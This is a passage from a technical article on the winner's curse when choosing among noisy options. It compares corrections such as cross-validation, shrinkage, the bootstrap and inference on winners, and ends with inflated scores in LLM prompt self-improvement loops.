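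In another simulation, the options were polynomials of different degrees, fitted to 81 noisy points. The best degree had an average squared error of 4.34, so its score, the negative of the error, was −4.34. On average, the highest estimated score was only 0.018 above this, while the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate was 0.190 below it. The highest score probably had little bias because all the polynomials were fitted to the same points, so the noise affected their scores in mostly the same way.

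Van Hasselt suggests computing both estimates. If they are close, the planner can trust them more, and the best option's value will often lie between them. Averaging them isn't safe, because either can be nearly right while the other is far off. Cross-validation's downward bias is useful to a planner who only wants to know whether some option beats the baseline, because a cross-validated estimate well above the baseline is good evidence that one does.

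### A test that came out worse than guessing

In a well-known demonstration of cross-validation from medical statistics, Varma and Simon (*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, 2006) created artificial patients from pure noise. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 gene measurements per sample that were unrelated to class. Any classifier would therefore be wrong about 50% of the time on new samples.

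They tuned two kinds of classifier on these datasets. For each setting, which corresponds to an option in a simulation, they estimated the error by ordinary cross-validation, and then they kept the setting with the lowest estimate. That estimate averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method that compares a sample with the average profile of each class, and 41.7% for support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary. Ordinary cross-validation had kept training and testing data apart within each setting, so the bias came from picking the best of many settings afterwards.

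Varma and Simon then added an outer loop. They removed one sample, repeated the entire tuning on the other 39 and tested the result on the sample they had removed, doing this for all 40 samples in turn. This is *nested* cross-validation. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone had defined the same procedure in 1974. For shrunken centroids it gave an average error of 54.2%. (Van Hasselt's paper sets this beside the 41.7%, but that figure belongs to the other classifier.)

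Nested cross-validation removed the optimism but overcorrected by 4.2 points. Varma and Simon attribute this to training each classifier in the outer loop on 39 samples, while the final one was trained on 40. Van Hasselt's explanation is a general downward bias, which arises because the procedure sometimes picks a setting that is not the best one.

Neither explanation can be right for this dataset, because it is pure noise. A classifier is wrong 50% of the time whether it is trained on 39 samples or 40, and whichever setting it uses. Both explanations could apply to Varma and Simon's other test, in which ten of the genes carried information. There, nested cross-validation estimated an error of 35.3% for support vector machines, and their true error was 32.0%.

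A third explanation fits better. Each dataset had exactly 20 samples of each class, so removing one leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other. A classifier that leans even slightly towards the more common class will then lean away from the right answer, and one that always guessed that class would be wrong every time. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this effect on random data in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. A fair test on such data gives an average AUC of 0.5, but leave-one-out gave 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests. They didn't examine Varma and Simon's experiment, but the conditions there were the same.

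The failure occurs because the proof assumes that the held-out data are independent of the data used to make the choice. Fixing the number of samples in each class breaks that independence, because the missing label can be worked out from the other 39. A planner can make the same mistake with a simulator. Suppose they reduce noise by forcing exactly half the rollouts to have rain. Setting aside one rainy rollout leaves more dry rollouts than rainy ones for making the choice. This makes the planner more likely to choose an option that does well in dry weather, which they then score on the rainy rollout.

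The remedy is to give every group the same mix of classes. When Austin and colleagues removed two samples at a time, one of each class, the average AUC returned to 0.50. When the numbers don't divide evenly, they propose also dropping a random sample of the opposite class from the training data. This raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 real datasets.

### Judging a rule over many small experiments

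Cross-validation estimates how well a rule for choosing performs, which is sometimes what the decision-maker wants to know. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) studied such rules at Netflix, which runs thousands of randomized experiments a year. In each experiment, groups of customers see different versions of the product, and a rule decides which version to launch. One possible rule launches the version with the largest gain in viewing, if that gain is statistically significant. The company wants the rule that produces the largest total gain in its main goal, such as keeping subscribers.

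The naive method applies each rule to past experiments and adds up the measured gains of the versions it would have launched. The winner's curse biases each of those gains upward, so adding more experiments doesn't average out the error. Chou and colleagues instead split the customers in each experiment into groups, apply the rule to all the groups but one, and measure the launched version's gain on the group left out. They repeat this with each group left out in turn and average the gains over all groups and experiments.

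Pooling experiments changes which error matters most. Across 100 studies like the running example, noise that averages out shrinks by a factor of 10, so a standard error of 2.2 points in one study becomes about 0.2. The shortfall of 0.40 with two groups is the same in every study, so it is now the larger error. With ten groups, the shortfall is 0.06 and the pooled standard error is about 0.3. Using many groups is therefore a better choice for evaluating a rule across many studies than for evaluating one decision.

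The naive method can also pick the wrong rule. Companies often choose between versions using a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to measure than the real goal. Heavy users tend both to click more and to stay subscribed, so if one version happens to get more of them, its clicks and its retention both look good by luck. Under the naive method, a rule based on clicks then appears to improve retention, even if attracting clicks keeps nobody subscribed. A held-out group has a different random mix of users, so this false gain disappears. In simulations by Chou and colleagues, the naive method ranked the worse of two proxies higher when experiments were small, while cross-validation ranked the better one higher at every size.

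They applied the method to 123 past experiments at Netflix and compared the existing rule with two that used a new proxy. One of the new rules looked much better than the other in the naive estimate, but the two were about equal under cross-validation. The cross-validated estimate also showed that the recommended rule would have increased the total gain by about 33% over the existing one. The evidence was moderate, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted it. The estimates barely moved as the number of groups increased, which suggests that the shortfall was small.

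#### Why a random sample size removes the shortfall

Even leave-one-out cross-validation evaluates choices made with one fewer rollout than the final choice uses. Shah and Li's result, described earlier, rules out an exact correction when the number of rollouts is fixed and the rule uses all of them. Chou and colleagues found an exact correction when the number is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for how many customers arrive in a given period.

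Let f(t) be the average value of the option that the rule chooses with t rollouts of each option. A study with m rollouts of each gives m leave-one-out scores, and each of them averages f(m − 1). The sum of its scores therefore averages m × f(m − 1). If the number of rollouts is Poisson with mean λ (lambda), then

m × probability of m rollouts = λ × probability of m − 1 rollouts

A study with three rollouts, for instance, produces three scores that each estimate f(2). This gives f(2) a weight of three times the probability of getting three rollouts, which equals λ times the probability of getting two. Every f(m) likewise gets a weight of λ times the probability of getting m rollouts. The sum of the scores therefore averages λ times the average of f(m), and that average is the value of the rule when it uses every rollout. Dividing the sum by λ gives an unbiased estimate of this value.

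The words "up to a scaling" in their statement of the result mean that the planner must divide the sum by λ, the expected number of rollouts, not by the number that took place. Dividing by λ doesn't affect the ranking of rules, since λ is the same for all of them, but it adds noise. With λ = 100, the actual number of rollouts typically differs from 100 by about 10, so each study's estimate is off by about 10%. That is about 5 points for a raw score of 52 but 0.2 points for an effect of 2, so the planner should apply the method to effects.

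The result doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because it concerns the value of the option a rule chooses, while the proof concerns the value of the best option, which the rule may miss. A planner can also create the required randomness deliberately by drawing the number of rollouts for each study from a Poisson distribution before starting.

#### A separate decision for every customer

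Some rules choose an option for each person. *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy* (Portugaly and Pfeiffer, 2018) is about experiments at Bing Ads, where a treatment might help some customers and harm others. A program learns from the experiment which customers to treat. Testing the program on the same customers would overstate its value, because it has partly fitted the chance variation in their results.

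Their solution replaces the groups with random resamples. The program draws as many customers as there are in the experiment, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It learns a rule from this resample, then repeats the process many times. To decide whether to treat a customer, it applies only the rules learned from resamples without that customer and combines the results, for example by majority vote.

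The experiment randomly determined which customers got the treatment. The decision about each customer depends on the other customers' treatment assignments and results, but not on the customer's own. The customer's own result, weighted according to the probability of the treatment they got, is therefore an unbiased measure of what the decision would do for them.

Each customer's decision comes from many rules instead of one, so an unlucky division into groups affects the estimate less. But as with ordinary cross-validation, the estimate measures the decisions used in the test. The rule the company deploys can make different decisions because it learns from all the resamples, including those that contain the customer.

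## Corrections that need no further rollouts

Cross-validation chooses with only some of the rollouts so that it can score the choice with the others. Other corrections let the planner choose with every rollout and then adjust the winner's score by calculation. They take almost no computing time, but each needs an assumption that scoring with fresh seeds doesn't.

### Shrinking the score

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the planner states a *prior*, a distribution describing the values that options of this kind tend to have. If the prior is normal with mean M and standard deviation τ, and the score has standard error s, the estimate of an option's value is

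estimate = λ × score + (1 − λ) × M, where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is the earlier formula for an option's expected value, with M in place of 50. Statisticians call the result the *posterior mean* and the pull towards M *shrinkage*. In the running example λ is one half, so the winner's average lead of 4.35 points shrinks to 2.18, which is its true average. The estimate is typically off by √λ × s, or 1.41 points.

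The formula doesn't contain the number of options, but the correction still grows with that number because it is proportional to the winner's lead. Senn (2008) applies the ordinary formula to the largest of several scores. The best of 100 options scores 7.09 points above 50 on average, and the correction removes half of that, 3.55 points, which is exactly its average overstatement.

Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Raw scores are right on average among options with the same true value, but the planner knows an option's score and not its value. The planner therefore needs estimates that are right on average among options with the same score, as shrunk scores are. Shrunk scores also stay right on average after selection, because the planner picks the winner by looking at scores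 alone.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*) prove, for experiments at Meta, that shrinkage needs no further correction when a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that pass. Shrinkage alone is not enough when the company tests one change many times and keeps only the experiments that pass, because the change has a single fixed value and the company is discarding the bad results. A planner who re-runs one option on new seeds until it scores well is doing the same thing.

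### If the prior is wrong

Suppose the planner believes the options' values have a standard deviation of 4 points when it is really 2. Then λ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the winner's 4.35 shrinks only to 3.48, still 1.31 points too high. If the intervention costs the equivalent of 3 points, the planner would recommend it and lose money. If the planner instead believes the standard deviation is 1, the estimate is 0.87, which is 1.31 points too low. Even with the correct λ, setting the prior mean M at 53, a 3-point error, shifts the estimate by 1.5 points.

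The shape of the prior also matters. Under a normal prior with τ = 2, an option that scores 20 points above the rest shrinks to 10, even though noise with a standard error of 2 could hardly explain such a lead. Mudd and colleagues therefore give each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the effect it measured. For the planner, this variance is (lead² + τ²) / 4. A lead of 20 then shrinks only to 19.2, and a lead of 4.35 shrinks to 2.56. If the normal prior was right, the second figure is a little too high, so the method gives up some accuracy in that case to avoid shrinking large leads too much.

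They tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, using the second run to judge the estimate from the first. Ordinary shrinkage cut the average absolute error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and their version cut it by 21%. Ordinary shrinkage shrank the largest effects too much. Noise in the second runs added error that no method can remove, so the real gains in accuracy were probably larger than these percentages.

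### Estimating the spread from the scores

A planner without a trustworthy prior can estimate one from the scores, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. The scores' variance is τ² + s² on average, so the planner can estimate s from the spread of the rollouts and subtract s² from this variance to estimate τ². The average of all the scores serves as the estimate of M.

The ten scores in the invented list, from 47.1 to 53.2, have a variance of 3.3, which is less than the 4 that noise alone should produce. The planner therefore concludes that the options don't differ and estimates each one, including the winner, at 50.1, very close to their true value of 50.

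Ten scores are too few to estimate their spread, and therefore λ, precisely. In the running example λ is 0.5, but in 80% of exercises the estimate will fall between 0 and 0.69. About one time in eight it will be 0, and the planner will wrongly conclude that the options are identical. With 100 options, the 80% range narrows to 0.39 to 0.58. With two options the method is unusable, because the planner has only one difference from which to estimate the spread. If the scores are 53 and 51, the method reports 52 for both.

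Berman and colleagues raise this objection and also argue that shrinkage towards the overall average underestimates an option that really is far better than the rest. If nine options are worth 50 and one is worth 60, the method will estimate the best one at about 57.4.

This correction does better in the running example. Its estimate of the winner's value is on average only 0.15 points too low, and it typically misses by 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for a planner who knows the true spread.

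Shared seeds make it easy to subtract too much noise variance. At a correlation of 0.75, the noise that separates the options has a variance of 1, not 4. A planner who subtracts 4 anyway will estimate τ² at about 1 instead of 4 and cut a typical lead of 3.44 points to 0.69, when the winner's true lead is 2.75.

### Using only the fact that the option won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) assumes nothing about how the options' values are spread. Suppose the scores are independent and normal, the winner scored 53.2 and the runner-up scored 52.0. The winner would have lost with any score below 52.0, so given that it won and given its rivals' scores, its score follows a *truncated* normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything below 52.0 cut off.

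For any value the winner might have, the planner can now calculate the distribution of its winning scores. If the winner is worth 50, only 35% of its winning scores would be 53.2 or higher. If it is worth 54, 78% would be. The share is exactly half at a value of 51.6, so 51.6 is the estimate. It is *median-unbiased*, meaning that the method's estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The 95% interval contains every value for which 53.2 would be in neither the lowest 2.5% nor the highest 2.5% of winning scores. It runs from 40.6 to 56.9, compared with 49.3 to 57.1 for the uncorrected interval.

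When one option is clearly ahead, the correction nearly disappears. If the runner-up had scored 45, for example, the cut-off would hardly matter and the estimate would stay at 53.2.

The method goes badly wrong when the top two scores are close. Suppose the runner-up scored 53.0, only 0.2 below the winner. The estimate falls to 39.5 and the interval runs from −20.6 to 55.3. An option worth 39.5 would almost never beat a score of 53.0, but when it did, it would usually win narrowly, as this one did. An ordinary option would also often win narrowly, which is why the interval is so wide. The other nine options all scored between 47 and 53, which makes a value of 39.5 hard to believe, but unlike shrinkage, this method doesn't use that information.

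#### Limiting the damage

Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid. The planner first computes an interval for the winner, wide enough that ten intervals built this way, one per option, would all contain their true values at once 99.5% of the time. For ten independent options, this means 3.48 standard errors either side of the score, or 46.2 to 60.2 for the winner. The planner then repeats the truncated-normal calculation, assuming that the winner's true value lies in that range. When the runner-up scored 53.0, the estimate becomes 46.5 and the new interval cannot extend below 46.2.

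The hybrid method's guarantee is weaker. With the first method, among all the exercises that any given option wins, 95% of the intervals contain that option's value. The hybrid's 95% holds only on average over whichever options win, so its interval may well miss the value of a poor option that wins through rare luck.

They applied both methods to Karlan and List's fundraising experiment, in which a charity sent each of 50,083 past donors one of 37 versions of a letter. The best version raised $1.52 per person and the runner-up $1.51.

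| Method | Estimate for the best letter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Truncated normal | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

A letter can't raise a negative amount, so the second row is useless as it stands, though its upper limit is informative. The hybrid estimate of $0.20 looks more sensible but is also suspect. It is one cent above the lower limit of its interval, and that limit is almost exactly the bottom of the wide first interval, 3.8 standard errors below $1.52. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the lower limit the method imposes, and the interval is more useful than the estimate.

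In simulations based on the same data, the corrections removed most of the bias but did not bring the estimates closer to the truth. The uncorrected estimate was too high nearly every time, by a median of $0.61, while the corrected estimates were too low by a median of $0.18. The median absolute error was $0.61 without correction, $0.65 with the truncated normal and $0.64 with the hybrid.

A second application compares these methods with empirical Bayes. In each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, Andrews and colleagues simulated picking the top third of neighbourhoods by estimated prospects for poor children. Ordinary 95% intervals for the picked neighbourhoods almost never contained the true value. Empirical Bayes intervals contained it less than 1% of the time in some zones and over 90% in others, while hybrid intervals contained it close to 95% of the time in every zone. Empirical Bayes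 usually had the smallest typical error, however, so it is the better choice for a planner who needs only a single good estimate, but its intervals are unreliable for one who must also state the uncertainty.

#### Choosing slightly at random

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the sharp cut-off by having the planner pick an option at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the score. The planner sets the steepness by deciding how much score they are willing to lose on average. If the top scores are 53.2 and 53.0 and the planner accepts an average loss of a tenth of the scores' standard deviation, the runner-up gets picked about 8% of the time. If the runner-up scored 52.0, it would almost never get picked.

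Randomizing the choice gives every option a chance of winning, so a narrow win no longer suggests a terrible option. In one example with normal data, truncated-normal intervals were on average about six times as long as this method's, and the randomized choice scored only a little lower than always taking the highest. Unlike the hybrid, the method keeps the guarantee for each possible winner. But the planner has to decide to use it before choosing, so it can't correct the estimate in a study where someone has already taken the top score.

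### Resampling the rollouts

The *bootstrap* treats the rollouts in hand as if they were the whole population. The correction goes as follows:

1. From each option's 100 rollouts, draw 100 at random with replacement.
2. Find the option with the highest average in this resample.
3. Subtract that option's original score from its resampled average. This is the winner's curse in the resample, where the planner knows the "true" values because they are the original scores.
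4. Repeat a few hundred times, average the differences and subtract the result from the winner's score.

The bootstrap correction needs no prior and doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it treats noise in the original scores as real differences between the options. Suppose all ten options have a true value of 50. Their scores still have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the bootstrap simulates options whose values have a spread of 2 points. The winner's curse averages 2.18 points in that simulation, but 3.08 when the options are equal. The corrected score is therefore still 0.90 points too high on average.

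More rollouts don't fix this, because they shrink the bias and the correction in proportion. With tied options, the bootstrap removes about 71% of the bias however many rollouts are run. Berman and colleagues attribute the failure to the maximum function, which has a kink where two options are equal. The error is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it doesn't disappear. With a true spread of 2 points, the correction averages 1.78 points instead of the 2.18 needed.

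One repair statisticians have proposed is to draw smaller resamples, which makes the resampled scores noisier and the correction larger. Another is to test whether the top options are tied and treat them as equal if they might be. Each adds a setting for the planner to choose. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, small resamples (7 customers out of 100) overcorrected and left the estimate too low when the options were close.

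### Which correction did best

Those simulations are the broadest comparison of these methods. In the main set, Berman and colleagues split 20 to 100 customers between two treatments and repeated each setting 20,000 times. Outcomes were normally distributed, and the gap between the treatments' mean outcomes ranged from zero to one standard deviation of a single customer's outcome.

They judged the methods on seven targets. Six are the average error, the mean squared error and the coverage of 95% intervals, each measured once against the winner's own value and once against the best option's value. The seventh is regret. The table gives the method they recommend for average error and for regret. Cross-fitting is their name for cross-validation with two groups.

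| Gap, in standard deviations of one outcome | Least biased for the winner's value | Least biased for the best option's value | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cross-fitting | cross-fitting | always zero |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | cross-fitting | bootstrap | uncorrected scores |
| 0.8 | uncorrected scores | uncorrected scores | uncorrected scores |

The uncorrected scores were best for choosing an option, while cross-fitting was best for estimating the winner's value without bias when the options were close. Choosing on half the data increases regret. For example, if two options differ by 2 points and each score has a standard error of 2, the paper's formula gives a regret of 0.48 points when the planner chooses with all the rollouts and 0.62 with half of them. The cross-validation procedure described earlier avoids this increase because its last step adopts the winner on all the rollouts.

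When the options are far apart, correcting makes the estimate worse, because there is almost no bias to remove and the correction adds noise. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the overstatement is only 0.07 standard errors for three options spaced three standard errors apart.

For mean squared error, the advice is less clear. When the treatments were tied, the paper's summary table favours shrinkage but its discussion favours the bootstrap. With a moderate gap, shrinkage and the uncorrected score each won in some settings. For intervals, the paper recommends splitting the sample when the treatments are tied and using the ordinary interval when the gap is large. In between, it recommends the hybrid method for the winner's value. For the best option's value, it recommends its own new method, which measures how far the planner would have to reweight the observed outcomes to make each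 candidate value fit.

They also simulated a commercial testing platform with 2 to 10 treatments and 5,700 visitors, where 82% of the treatments had no effect. Cross-fitting again had the least bias with few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number of treatments grew. The uncorrected scores again had the lowest regret throughout.

A planner should not read the gaps in the table literally, because their effect depends on the standard error of the scores, and these experiments had at most 50 customers per treatment. In the running example, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 points, or two standard errors with 100 rollouts per option. With 10,000 rollouts it would be 20 standard errors, and the uncorrected score would be fine. The planner also doesn't know the true gap. The observed gap between the top two scores is a rough guide, but selection affects it too.

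### Assumptions or rollouts

The table compares these corrections to using fresh seeds in the running example, where the options' values have a standard deviation of 2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and noise.

| Estimate of the winner's value | Average error | Typical error | Extra rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | +2.18 | 2.7 | none |
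| Shrunk, spread known to be 2 | 0 | 1.4 | none |
| Shrunk, spread wrongly taken as 4 | +1.31 | 2.0 | none |
| Shrunk, spread estimated from the ten scores | −0.15 | 1.8 | none |
| Score on fresh seeds | 0 | 2.0 | 100 |

Shrinkage with a correct prior is as accurate as 200 fresh rollouts of the winner. If the prior is wrong by a factor of two, the typical error is about the same as with 100 fresh rollouts, but the estimate tends to be too high, unlike the fresh score. Shrinkage is the obvious choice when each rollout takes a day, but there is little reason to argue about priors when 200 rollouts take an hour.

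The planner can also combine the shrunk score with a score from fresh rollouts. In the example, with 100 fresh rollouts, the best combination gives the shrunk score a weight of two thirds and the fresh score a weight of one third. Its typical error is 1.2 points.

Fresh rollouts can also test the prior, but one study is not enough. A planner who wrongly assumes a spread of 4 will predict a fresh lead of 3.48 points and get 2.18 on average. A single comparison has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the difference of 1.3 would go unnoticed. Over 25 studies, the standard error of the average falls to 0.5, which is small enough for the mistake to start to show.

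## Searches that learn from earlier scores

The corrections described so far mostly start from a list of options the planner fixed before running any of them. Many searches instead use earlier scores to choose which options to try next. The planner scores a few signal timings, makes small changes to the best one, scores the new versions and continues from whichever does best. The CMA-ES algorithm in Metoyer's experiment works roughly like this, as do programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions.

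In such a search, the earlier rollouts help determine which options exist. Suppose the planner scores ten worthless options with a standard error of 2 points, then creates three variants of the highest scorer. Even without the scores, we can tell which of the ten got lucky, because only that option has variants. Each score was unbiased when the planner ran the rollouts, but once we know which option has variants, we should expect its score to be 3.08 points too high on average and the other nine to be 0.34 points too low.

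Variants run on the old seeds can also inherit luck, because a variant that behaves much like its parent benefits from the same lucky draws. If the variant's and parent's scores have a correlation of 0.75, and the ten original options had independent luck, the variant's score is 2.3 points too high on average before the planner has selected it. If the planner runs the variants on new seeds instead, their first scores are unbiased.

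### A search designed to mislead

Ranking-and-selection procedures, which guarantee a chosen probability of picking the best option, also assume a fixed list of options. Simulation researchers sometimes run one on the options a search has returned, and reuse the search's rollouts to save computing time. In *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection after Search*, Eckman and Henderson (2016) tested how much this reuse can weaken the guarantee, using an adversarial search that draws on the options' true values to make the rollouts misleading.

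At each step, the search checks whether the truly best option so far also has the highest score. If it does, the search adds an option that is 1 point better. If it doesn't, the search adds an option that is 1 point worse, which leaves the misleading ranking in place. Each option gets ten rollouts with a standard deviation of 1 point, so an option outscores one that is 1 point better about 1.3% of the time. A search with hundreds of steps is therefore very likely to make such a mistake and keep it.

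Eckman and Henderson ran four procedures on the search's rollouts, each meant to be right at least 95% of the time, and varied the number of options from 10 to 1,000. Bechhofer's procedure, which picks one option, was right as little as 75% of the time. A version of Gupta's procedure, which returns a shortlist meant to contain the best option, included it as little as 50% of the time. Both assume the amount of noise is known. Two procedures that estimate the noise from the data never fell below 95%, probably because they are overly cautious.

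No real search knows the true values, so these figures describe a worst case. In a poster with the same title, Eckman and Henderson (2020) conclude that the guarantees fail in general but that conservative procedures are likely robust. They also point out that a search tends to return options of similar value as it progresses, so a guarantee that requires the best option to lead by a set margin may not apply. Using separate seeds for every option doesn't remove the problem. *Reusing Search Data in Ranking and Selection* (2018) shows that the dependence appears even when all the random inputs are independent, because the search uses the scores to choose new options.

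### Keeping whatever scores better

The simplest search of this kind keeps one option at a time, called the *incumbent*. It tries a few changes and replaces the incumbent if the best change scores higher. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied this rule in programs where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four tasks it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The program scored each version on the same small set of test questions in every round. These questions correspond to the seeds in a simulation.

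A version's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. Hu and Tang split the error in this gain into a part shared by all versions and a part specific to each. If the incumbent did unusually badly on these questions, all four new versions look better than they are by the same amount. This shared error can't change which version ranks first, but it can change whether the program accepts that version. The separate errors do affect the ranking, and they accounted for 44% to 60% of the error variance in Hu and Tang's experiments.

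The separate errors cause the winner's curse derived earlier for a single round of selection, which equals m(k) × s² / √(τ² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the separate error and m(4) = 1.03. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the top version's lead over the average version in its round was real, depending on the model and task.

Accepting only apparent gains adds more bias, even when there is just one new version. Suppose the version is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, and its measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. It looks better only if random error adds more than 2 points to its measured gain, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 3.05 points, so the program records an average gain of about 1 point for a change that actually loses 2. Better versions are overestimated less, so the bias is largest when most proposals are harmful.

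The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the incumbent, and the average change ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 percentage points.

New seeds in every round do not solve this. Suppose every proposed change makes an option 2 points worse, each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the planner tries four changes per round. In about half the rounds, at least one change looks like an improvement, and the planner accepts the one with the largest measured gain. That change appears to add 1.2 points on average but makes the option 2 points worse. After 20 rounds, the recorded gains total about 12 points, while the option has become about 20 points worse. Hu and Tang prove the general result, assuming that proposals stay equally harmful. That assumption becomes less plausible as the option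 deteriorates, because a bad option is easier to improve.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

When the search reuses its seeds, the incumbent keeps the lucky score that got it accepted, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Suppose an incumbent with a true value of 50 has a stored score of 53.2. A candidate with a true value of 52, whose score has an independent standard error of 2, beats the stored score only 27% of the time. If the planner re-ran the incumbent on new seeds when testing the candidate, the candidate would win 76% of the time.

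The stored score also keeps out bad candidates. A candidate with a true score of 48 would beat the stored 53.2 less than 1% of the time, compared with 24% if the planner re-ran the incumbent. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It works only if the candidate doesn't share the incumbent's luck. A candidate that differs from the incumbent by a few words will probably answer the same questions correctly, in which case most of the luck cancels when the two scores are compared.

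Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use the effect in a test for whether a further round of training improved a model that had won an earlier comparison. Each old question needs only one new answer because the winner has already answered it, while a fresh question needs two. With 334 new answers, they can compare the two models on 295 questions (256 old and 39 fresh), instead of 167 if every question were fresh. They use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. They prove that the chance of approving an update that doesn't help is at most 5%.

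The proof requires the update planned for each possible winner to be fixed before anyone sees the selection scores. A program breaks that condition if it shows a model its mistakes on the old questions and then tests the model's rewrite on the same questions. Reusing questions also makes real improvements harder to detect. In two experiments planned in advance, Chen and Li did not establish that their method led to more accurate models than a well-calibrated test on fresh questions at the same cost.

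The loops in Hu and Tang's study show a pattern consistent with lock-in. In the first round, before anything had been selected on the questions, the measured gains of accepted changes were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 questions. The model of shared and separate errors predicted 9.0. The two agree only on average, and in one setting the error was 12.9 points while the model predicted 7.0. When changes were accepted against an already selected incumbent, their measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh questions.

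Each overstated gain still adds to the total inflation. If a change appears to gain 8 points but really gains 3, the incumbent's score becomes 5 points more inflated. Relative to the starting instruction, this inflation reached 13.6 points in the later rounds with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

### Results over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses for their main experiment before the first run. They used two small language models and three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer needed (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They ran each setting eight times. They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out questions and took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the rule of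 accepting any apparent gain.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Larger model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Smaller model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Smaller model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the recorded score rose 12.5 points in the loops with 16 questions, while real accuracy fell slightly. Using more questions improved the final instruction on TREC, but the study found no clear improvement on the maths problems.

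A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (2026) describes the simple rule as a long series of uncorrected significance tests on the same data. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate among the tests, but an open-ended search has no fixed number of tests. *PACE* proposes a test that stays valid however often the program checks the data. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version answers a question correctly, and halves it whenever only the old version does. It accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. That takes at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with only 16 questions. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several versions first, or reusing the questions across rounds, invalidates the test's guarantee.

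They ran three stricter rules over whole runs:

- The first accepted a version only if it passed McNemar's test at the 5% level.
- The second chose a version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.
- The third used a threshold calculated by Bayes' rule from the results of a pilot run.

None of the alternatives beat simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, using McNemar's test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. On average, choosing and confirming on separate halves ended 1.6 points behind simple acceptance, and the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points behind. Noise could explain these last two differences.

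McNemar's test may have done so badly because it accepted too few changes. In 32 runs with 16 questions, it accepted only three, none of them harmful. Simple acceptance let through 69, of which 19 were harmful, but the other 50 included most of the available improvement. Hu and Tang also suggest that the incumbent's inflated score may already make simple acceptance cautious, in which case a stricter rule would only add to that caution.

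Inflated scores also appeared in GEPA, a widely cited program that uses a language model to improve prompts. GEPA scores its candidates on one fixed set of validation questions and keeps the highest scorer. With 16 validation questions, the measured improvement was 38.8 points on TREC, compared with a real improvement of 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, compared with 1.2. GEPA's published results aren't affected because they come from separate test sets.

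### Auditing the gain

To correct the inflated scores, Hu and Tang audited the search by scoring the starting instruction and the late-stage incumbent on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a search with 16 questions needs. The table compares the audit with the search's own scores, with errors in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Average error, 16 selection questions | Typical error | Average error, 256 selection questions | Typical error |
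|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Search's own scores, shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

The 64-question audit removes the average error, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in the 16-question searches. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions. When the search used 256 questions, its scores were slightly too high on average but typically closer to the truth than the audit's. Shrinkage also looks good on average, but its estimates for individual models and tasks ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high, because it corrects only the separate errors and misses the shared error that builds up in the incumbent.

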